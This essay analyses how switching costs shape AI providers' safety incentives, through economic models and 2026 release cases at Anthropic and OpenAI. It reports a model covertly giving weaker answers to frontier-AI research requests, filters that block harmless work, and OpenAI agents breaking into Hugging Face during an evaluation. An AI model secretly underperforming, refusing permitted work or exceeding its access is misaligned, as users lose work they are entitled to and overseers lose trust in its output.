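A safeguard is easier to approve if it won't lose the company many customers, whoever has the final say at Anthropic or OpenAI. High switching costs mean fewer existing customers would leave over a safeguard. But they also make it more expensive to lose new customers by releasing a product late.

### When a safeguard drives a customer away

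Call the cost of a safeguard to one customer c. It might be the time developers lose when a model refuses a harmless request, or the trouble of proving their identity before they can use a model for security work. The customer's switching cost is s, as before. If provider A has the safeguard and provider B doesn't, a customer of A leaves only if

c > A's advantage in quality and price + s.

Suppose A and B are equally good and charge the same, and the fifty-developer company from the earlier examples uses A. A's new misuse filter wrongly blocks some harmless work, and each developer loses half an hour a month as a result. At $100 an hour, that is $2,500 a month for the company, or $25,000 over the ten months in which it would benefit from moving. Its switching cost is $50,000, so it stays, but it would leave if switching were free.

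A can use that $50,000 only once. If it already charges $4,000 a month more than B, that uses up $40,000 over the ten months, and the filter can take only 12 minutes of each developer's time a month before the company leaves. A provider interested only in profit would normally choose the higher price, unless the filter also saves it money on lawsuits or scandals. Lock-in leaves room for strict safeguards, but the provider must be willing to give up some income for them.

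When switching costs more than it is worth, a provider can be stricter than its customers would like, but it can also be more careless. Suppose B's agent is much less likely than A's to leak customers' code, and this is worth $25,000 to the company over ten months. The company still stays with A, because moving would cost $50,000.

This protection mostly covers work customers have already built, since they can start new projects on B. A could therefore lose very few customers over an unpopular safeguard and still lose much of its growth.

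### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a provider has a new coding agent ready, and its safety staff ask for another month of testing. During that month, 2,000 teams that would have bought the agent sign up with a rival instead. Each would have brought in $1,000 in margin that month. If they all switch to the provider as soon as it releases the agent, the delay costs it 2,000 × $1,000 = $2 million.

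If each team instead becomes locked in to the rival, the provider also loses what it could have earned from that team later. With a switching cost of $50,000 per team, that loss could be as much as $50,000 each, or $100 million in all.

The more a delay for testing costs the provider, the more the testing has to reduce the risk of failure to be worth the money. Suppose a failure would cost the provider $500 million. If the delay costs $2 million, the testing pays for itself by lowering the chance of failure by 0.4 percentage points. If the delay costs $102 million, the testing has to lower that chance by more than 20 points.

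The $100 million assumes that competition doesn't force the provider to give up its later margins in early discounts. If the provider had to offer each team $50,000 to sign up, it would lose nothing by missing them. If the discount were $20,000, about what OpenAI's two free months of Codex were worth to the fifty-developer company, the loss would be up to $60 million. The example also assumes that the teams won't wait a month for a better agent, though some probably would.

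In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson cites the economic result that a company's customer base should be worth the total cost of switching those customers to a competitor. For the 2,000 teams, that is the same $100 million. Anderson argues that this made it rational for Microsoft to follow the philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Microsoft also had a reason to neglect security in Windows, because strict controls would have made work harder for the outside developers it needed to attract.

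Windows had strong network effects, though, and coding agents have much weaker ones. An article in Lawfare argues that AI products in general have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. Entering the market early is therefore probably worth less to the maker of a coding agent than it was to Microsoft.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) names switching costs as one source of first-mover advantage. In its model, two firms can each release a product now or test it and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, but an unsafe product may cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the damage. Competition can make both firms release early even when they would earn more in total by waiting. This becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows.

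In the model, firms can also release later than would maximize their joint profit. If testing reveals little and the two products are likely to share flaws, each firm may wait for the other to release first and discover the problems. A larger first-mover advantage makes waiting less attractive. Lock-in could therefore get a useful product to market sooner, though this is of little benefit if the product is dangerous.

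### Before and after customers are won

A team choosing its first provider has no switching cost yet. If A's misuse filter would cost the team $25,000 and the two products are otherwise equal, the team will choose B. A could offset the filter's cost with a $25,000 discount, but discounts for 2,000 new teams a month would cost A $50 million a month. Existing teams with a $50,000 switching cost would stay with A despite the filter, because switching would cost them more than the filter does.

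In theory, a provider has an incentive to apply unpopular safeguards lightly while it is winning customers and tighten them later. The incentive is reversed for protections that customers want, such as careful handling of their code, because a provider can promise a lot at the start and let standards slip once customers find it hard to leave.

Old and new customers often use the same model, so a provider can't fully separate the two groups. As with a public price list, it has to choose one level of safeguards for everyone. When the market is growing fast, new customers count for more in that choice, so lock-in is more likely to weaken safeguards that customers dislike. As growth slows, existing customers should count for more, and their difficulty in leaving should help protect those safeguards.

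Success can also make a company more careful because it has a reputation to lose. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which an established company must meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Meeting the standard makes the established company's model perform somewhat worse, so a newcomer with limited training data can overtake it even if the established company has unlimited data. The paper leaves out switching costs, but these would slow the loss of customers to the less careful newcomer, which is one of the better arguments that lock-in can help safety.

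### When customers pay for accidents

Many customers want safer models because a model's mistakes hurt them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies such a market, in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider loses nothing directly.

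The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. Each company then negotiates its access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally chooses how much to sell. Spending buys training examples, and more examples mean fewer accidents. Each company wants the equivalent of

target = (β × b × g ÷ p)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

examples. Here b is how expensive accidents are, β is how quickly examples reduce them, g is how much profit the company loses when its costs rise, and p is the price of an example. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one company's work, so n of them are worth only n^ρ of the company's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The company buys enough to make up the difference, or none if the provider has already reached the target.

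Some invented numbers show where the provider falls short. There are 160 companies, each with a target of 100. Examples cost $1 each, β is 1, ρ is 0.5, and access fees are flat. The provider gets half the gain from each negotiation. By Tsoy's formulas, it buys 1,600 examples, which are worth 40 to each company, and each company adds 60. Total spending is

1,600 + 160 × 60 = $11,200.

If the provider bought 6,400 examples, they would be as useful to each company as 80 of its own. Each company would then add only 20, and total spending would fall to $9,600. The provider doesn't do this because it would pay for every extra example but get back only half of what the companies save.

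Every company reaches 100 either way, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make anyone less safe. But if the companies couldn't add training themselves, the provider would buy about 5,400 examples, and each company would end up with the equivalent of 74. Toolmakers that use a closed model may be closer to this second case, because they can add filters and tests but usually can't do much to retrain the model.

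In Tsoy's model, competition between the companies tends to increase safety spending. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so companies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. But competition also lowers their profits, which can reduce their safety spending. A minimum safety standard never lowers safety as long as everyone stays in the market, but a very strict one might drive the provider out.

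Tsoy's appendix considers several competing providers and assumes that switching is somewhat difficult, since otherwise the providers would undercut one another until none made a profit. A company that could move to another provider negotiates a lower fee, but safety spending stays the same. An open-weight model also lowers fees for companies that don't use it. A company that does use it loses the benefit of the provider's safety training and may be less safe as a result.

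On this account, switching costs determine who gets the money but don't affect how safe the product is. This conclusion rests on the strong assumptions that buyers know how safe the product is, that fees adjust to reflect its safety, and that extra safety training never makes it less useful. The account includes nothing like the misuse filter that blocks harmless work. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and competition for new customers, so it is most relevant to ordinary mistakes that hurt the buyer.

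### Racing to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, start from nearly the opposite assumption, that safety precautions make a team less likely to win. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions, on a scale from 0 to 1, are the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise it causes a disaster. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, each chooses

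precautions = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

There are n teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The "enmity", e, is how bad a rival's success would be for a team. It ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if losing would be as bad as a disaster.

When μ and e are both 1 and there are two teams, precautions are 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5 with two teams, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

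The model doesn't include customers, but lock-in should have much the same effect as a higher e, because a company that finishes second loses more if buyers can't easily switch to its product afterward.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a lab with a one-year lead has 2.5 times each rival's odds of winning. Gan notes that arriving first may not decide who wins, for example because customers can switch to a later model. In the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a lead matters half as much, the labs slow down and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, the risk rises to 81 percent.

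Gan takes the 75 percent figure from someone else's scenario, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size. The model also assumes that labs earn nothing from customers along the way. A real company with steady income from locked-in developers might feel less need to hurry.

Lock-in could also affect the number of competitors. Gan's risk figure falls from 75 to 53 percent when there are two labs instead of three. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. If high switching costs kept new companies out, they might therefore reduce racing. But a big firm that charges its locked-in customers more can also leave an opening for smaller rivals.

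People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants weren't running AI companies, but the result suggests that a company losing developers to a rival may be the most tempted to take risks with safety.

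| Account | Before customers are won | After customers are won | If switching is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard inequality | Unpopular safeguards cost sales | The provider can be stricter or more careless than customers want | Customers' wishes carry more weight |
| Customers pay for accidents | The provider may spend too little because it gets only part of the benefit | Companies may add safety training of their own | Safety stays the same and fees fall |
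| Race to be first | Companies cut precautions or speed up | No prediction, because the race is over | Losing matters less, so companies take more care |

### What decides the direction

The effect of high switching costs on safety depends largely on whether buyers can tell how safe a product is. A team that expects to be stuck with its choice has good reason to compare products carefully. If it can see that one provider's testing was better, an extra month of testing may win that provider more customers than the delay loses.

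If buyers can't tell which AI providers are careful about safety, the careful ones have trouble charging more for it. Anderson explains this with a well-known example about used cars. Half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer $2,000, so the owners of the good cars refuse to sell, and soon only bad cars are left on the market. An AI provider could also weaken a hidden protection after customers have signed up, and the customers wouldn't know they had a reason to leave.

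The risk also depends on what competitors know about one another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, letting two teams see each other's capability raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent when μ and e are both 1. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin* because the firms in their model can respond to each other. A firm that immediately sees its rival stop developing more dangerous technology may stop as well, but if the news travels too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Public evidence that a company has paused therefore seems more useful than an announcement of how capable its next model will be.

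Who bears the losses from poor security also matters. Anderson describes how, when customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

If a coding agent deletes its user's database, the user has a strong reason to find a safer one, so easy switching rewards careful providers. Safeguards that stop an agent from helping someone attack a hospital mainly protect other people, and most users notice only that the safeguards slow down their own work. Careful providers can then lose customers when switching is easy, and lock-in gives them some protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when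 harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

Making the provider legally responsible could reduce harm to outsiders. But in Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from customers to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability increases safety if training can prevent most accidents. If training can't, it may mainly reduce profits and leave less money for safety work.

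Rules that cover every provider would remove most of the conflict. If A and B must both use the same misuse filter, c is the same for both, and no customer gains by switching to avoid the filter, whatever the switching cost. If every provider must spend the same extra month testing, rivals can't sign up the 2,000 teams in the meantime. The provider loses about $2 million in margin but no longer risks losing the other $100 million.

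In Gan's main scenario, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent if only one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, and to 6 percent if all three do. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race as strong as before.

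Companies might restrain themselves without a rule if a disaster would threaten enough of their own profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms can then advance their models only as fast as safety improves, each holding back because it expects the other to do the same. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their unreleased models are, since one could build a large lead before the other noticed.

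## How developer revenue enters release decisions

Companies can hide how capable an unreleased model is, so outsiders learn most about it when the company releases it or explains why it won't. A careful release is good evidence of caution only if the company had little else to gain from releasing the model that way.

### Eight choices in one release

After training a coding model, a provider has to make at least eight decisions, and its safety staff and sales staff would often make them differently.

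| Choice | What a safety team would want | What a sales team would want |
|---|---|---|
| Date | As late as the tests require | Before a rival's launch |
| Tests | Outside testers finish, and staff fix what they find | Enough to reassure buyers |
| Access | Known organizations first | Everyone who can pay |
| API | Closed until monitoring works there | Open for token sales, or closed to favor the company's own tool |
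| Safeguards | Block anything doubtful | Block nothing a customer would miss |
| Customers' data | Keep it long enough to spot attacks | Keep none if a big client objects |
| Price | No strong view, though a high price slows abuse | Low enough to win new teams |
| Old model | Retire it early if its safeguards are weaker | Keep it until customers are ready to move |

Testing takes longest when a model is more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment, and concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable one. Anthropic also sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in a conclusion that can allow an earlier release.

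Safety and commercial reasons for delaying a release are hardest to tell apart when the delay applies to the API. In a first-party tool, the provider controls the harness and can change a safeguard for everyone at once. Through the API, it may see only a single key for requests from thousands of a toolmaker's users, so a safety team could reasonably want to open the API later than the first-party tool. But the delay also gives the provider's own agent a model that competing tools can't yet offer.

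OpenAI staged a release this way in February 2026, when it offered GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users in Codex and said it was still working to open the API safely. Safety was a plausible reason for the delay, since Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) had reported in December that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. But the delay also meant that a start-up that had built its own agent on the API had to wait, which gave its programmers a reason to try Codex in the meantime. OpenAI would have had reason to stage the launch this way whether it wanted to limit risk or win Codex users.

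A shortage of chips can produce the same pattern. A company that can't serve everyone has to limit access, and it may prefer to describe the limit as a precaution.

### Four tests of motive

Four questions help to separate these explanations.

If a release decision loses a company money by turning away buyers, the company probably has some reason besides this quarter's revenue, though it may be protecting its reputation to help later sales.

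A rule that limits access to a model can give the company a competitive advantage if it doesn't apply equally to the company's own tools. If Claude Code and Cursor lose access on the same day, Anthropic gains no advantage over Cursor.

Did the company publish the rule beforehand? It is hard to tailor a rule to a product that doesn't exist yet.

A company's decision to withhold a model is stronger evidence that the model is dangerous if rivals with different commercial interests do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both make money by controlling access to closed models, so their agreement that a model is too dangerous to share is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from a company that gives its models away.

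A safeguard can fail all four tests and still be a good idea, because self-interested companies sometimes do useful things.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from nearly all its customers. It gave access only to members of a program described in *Project Glasswing*, who were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

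Anthropic gave members $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source groups, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The credits were worth less than 1 percent of its second-quarter revenue, and honoring them cost Anthropic less than their list price. Going two months without sales to developers may have cost it more, but probably not a huge amount, because the model was expensive and Anthropic was short of computing power. Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens was five times what Opus 4.8 later cost. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reports that customers were running into tighter limits and periodic outages that spring.

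The restriction kept the model from ordinary users of both Claude Code and Cursor, so it gave Anthropic's tool no advantage. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published in advance the level of hacking ability at which it would withhold a model. It did say the restriction would end once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, but it left that judgment to itself.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the rollout "fear-based marketing". By August, OpenAI was also releasing models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When a competitor adopts a precaution it had mocked, that is fairly good evidence that the danger was real, even if both companies have other reasons to limit access to their best models.

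### Fable 5 and the hurry to release it

On June 9, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only approved partners could use Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that check for misuse) look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they find one, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

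Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale just over a week earlier (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A new flagship model helps a share sale. But in the month before launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let a user bypass the safeguards entirely, and found none.

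The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. A safety team might well have asked for a few more weeks to see whether the institute would succeed.

Anthropic instead made the safeguards stricter than it thought ideal so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Much of the burden of releasing quickly therefore fell on customers. Anthropic expected fewer than 5 percent of sessions to trigger the fallback, so the developer in the earlier example, who runs 800 coding sessions a month, would be interrupted up to 40 times a month. If each interruption wastes a minute, the fifty-developer company loses about $3,300 a month, or $33,000 over ten months. Switching would cost it $50,000, so it would stay even if an equally good rival had no such safeguards. If each interruption wasted two minutes, the company would lose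 about $67,000 over the same period and would leave.

At least one developer left over this kind of friction. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, Marble (2026) gave Claude's new identity checks as the reason for moving to open-weight models. Marble also complained about the safeguards on recent models, and expected the move to cause only a short-term loss of productivity.

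Anthropic opened Fable 5 to API customers on the first day. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost only until June 22, and would then have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had more capacity. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to draw programmers from outside tools into Claude Code, it would have done roughly the opposite. This still made commercial sense, because a company short of chips earns more by selling tokens at API prices than by including them in a flat-rate plan.

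### The limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 had another safeguard that gave users no notice. When the model detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it would deliberately give a less effective answer. Goldman found this described in the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic.

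Researchers and developers began protesting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy gave much more credibility to the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior.

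The policy does badly on the four tests. It cost almost nothing in sales, since it affected very few requests and didn't turn away the customers who sent them. It left Anthropic's own researchers free to do what it hindered others from doing. Anthropic disclosed it on the day it took effect, deep inside a long document, and there seems to be no public example of a rival doing the same.

A safety argument for such a limit is that AI that speeds up AI research may be especially dangerous. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating the actors most willing to break its terms. But a company worried about acceleration in general would have to slow its own research too.

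Anthropic apologized the next day and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take time to get right. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because they allowed it to "ship quickly".

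Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept it, so developers got more information as a result of the protest, but no more help with training models.

### How customers changed the data rule

Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* replaced this arrangement for those models from June 9 with 30-day retention on every platform, partly so Anthropic could detect attacks spread over many requests. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data for safety purposes.

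The rule passes two of the tests. It applied to both Anthropic's own products and the cloud companies' platforms, and it was expensive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the change "carries real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz notes that the company discussed the problem in its S-1. The rule does poorly on advance notice, because Anthropic announced it with the launch and applied it the same day.

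Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price*. On September 1 Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. It keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring checks them for misuse. This could give Anthropic and its customers most of what they want, though customers who leave will probably have one more Anthropic-specific system to replace.

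Until the system was ready, Anthropic would let eligible customers use Fable with no retention. But the same announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), said that some recent misuse had involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

Anthropic offered the same interim terms for the more capable Fable 5.2 when it launched on November 9. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. So for at least ten weeks, some customers could use these models without a safeguard Anthropic had required in June. The classifiers still applied, and an established business is presumably less likely to misuse a model than a stranger. But this still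 seems to be the clearest public case of customers' demands weakening a safeguard.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the charge for rereading cached text by 75 percent and kept basic token prices the same, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The cut matters most to developers running long agent sessions. Anthropic estimated that typical jobs would cost 25 percent less. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the model as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

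### One model under two names

Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos in each later version. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs, which the company had recently expanded.

Anthropic charges the same for both versions, so it earns nothing extra per token for removing safeguards, though a company could use a split like this to charge professionals more. The split still helps sales because Anthropic can sell the product of one expensive training run to the general public and also keep security firms that would find Fable useless for much of their work. Anthropic gives up some revenue compared with selling a model without safeguards to everyone, but earns much more than it would under a restriction like the one on Mythos Preview.

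Fable's safeguards apply in both Claude Code and outside tools. Most of Anthropic's applications automatically pass a flagged request to an older model. But API customers have to configure this themselves, as Anthropic explains in its description of Fable 5.2.

Anthropic has also narrowed some of the safeguards. At first, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends that choice by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, but it also introduces changes to block fewer harmless requests. Sales and safety staff should both want fewer harmless requests blocked, so a narrower filter is evidence of commercial pressure only if it also lets more dangerous requests through.

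### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires at each level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Much of the other work on Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and the company prioritized safety research in the move.

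OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks, which adds about $1 to every $5 spent running a monitored model. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

The pause does well on the first two tests, because it came at OpenAI's expense and restricted only OpenAI. The result on the third is mixed, because OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before but announced the pause only afterward. The pause also followed a very public break-in, when doing nothing would have looked reckless to customers and regulators. Anthropic didn't follow, arguing, according to Axios, that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require such a pause.

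An earlier decision is less open to this doubt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. The pause affected a small number of the company's staff.

OpenAI stopped training runs in August but left all its products available to customers, including Codex, and kept its revenue. The pause probably delayed Astra's launch. Even that may not have hurt OpenAI much, since Mowshowitz's account of why Anthropic struggled in the third quarter includes how impressive Astra was. If a few weeks' lead locked in customers for years, the pause should have hurt OpenAI more.

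OpenAI paused again from September to October. A second pause so soon suggests that the August changes hadn't been enough, which is awkward for a company to admit while courting corporate clients. Like the first pause, this one interrupted OpenAI's own work and left existing products on sale.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

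The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of models that write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Some analysts questioned Amazon's motives because it also competes with Anthropic.

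Because the government forced the withdrawal, it is evidence of how a sudden withdrawal affects customers, not of how Anthropic weighs safety against sales. Customers got no notice, whereas Anthropic gives about 60 days when it retires a model. But few could have built much on a three-day-old model, and all the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, still worked. Most customers could switch by changing the model name and accepting somewhat weaker results.

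That backup would have failed if the order had covered every Claude model. Suppose a company's agent works only with Claude, and the company loses $5,000 each weekday the agent is down. Fable was unavailable for 12 full weekdays, so a shutdown of all Claude models for the same period would cost $60,000. Preparing a second provider might cost $18,000, as it did for the furniture shop. The preparation pays for itself if the chance of such a shutdown is above 30 percent, or above 3 percent for a company that would lose $50,000 a day.

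The Department of War said on June 15 that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". It had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, though mainly because of its own dispute with the company. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, suggested that foreign customers might shift toward models made at home, which is easier in China than in Europe.

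Fable also came back on somewhat worse terms. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limits on Fable for another seven days and then had to buy credits. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer for access.

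Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition in its press releases. If the warnings about Mythos were partly marketing, as Altman had claimed, they also carried a serious commercial risk.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety promises conditional on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so this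 clause may change.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the precautions it would take on its own from those it recommends for the industry. It also dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

A reasonable argument for such conditions is that, in Gan's race model, the risk falls far more when all three labs slow down than when only one does.

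A rival that drops an unpopular safeguard is also the one most likely to attract developers who dislike that safeguard. OpenAI's clause therefore allows it to relax a safeguard just when keeping it would lose the most sales. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the rival's protections are comparable. The requirement to stay stronger than the rival helps somewhat, but a company can meet it and still weaken its safeguards each time a careless competitor does.

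Anthropic takes a similar position on the speed of development. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, it released Fable 5 while calling for a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz writes that the S-1 makes clear that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but thinks the other parts of pacing must apply across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier companies signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

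OpenAI's August pause is a counterexample, because the company slowed down without waiting for anyone else. It suggests that a company can withstand pausing alone for two weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a company could withstand a year-long pause, which would give rivals time to win over thousands of teams and release several better models.

Some commitments don't depend on what competitors do. To settle the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI must obey those laws even if a rival is careless.

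A company can also accept outside evaluation even if its competitors don't, partly because it needn't delay a launch. On November 5, METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of how AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic released its next models four days later, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).
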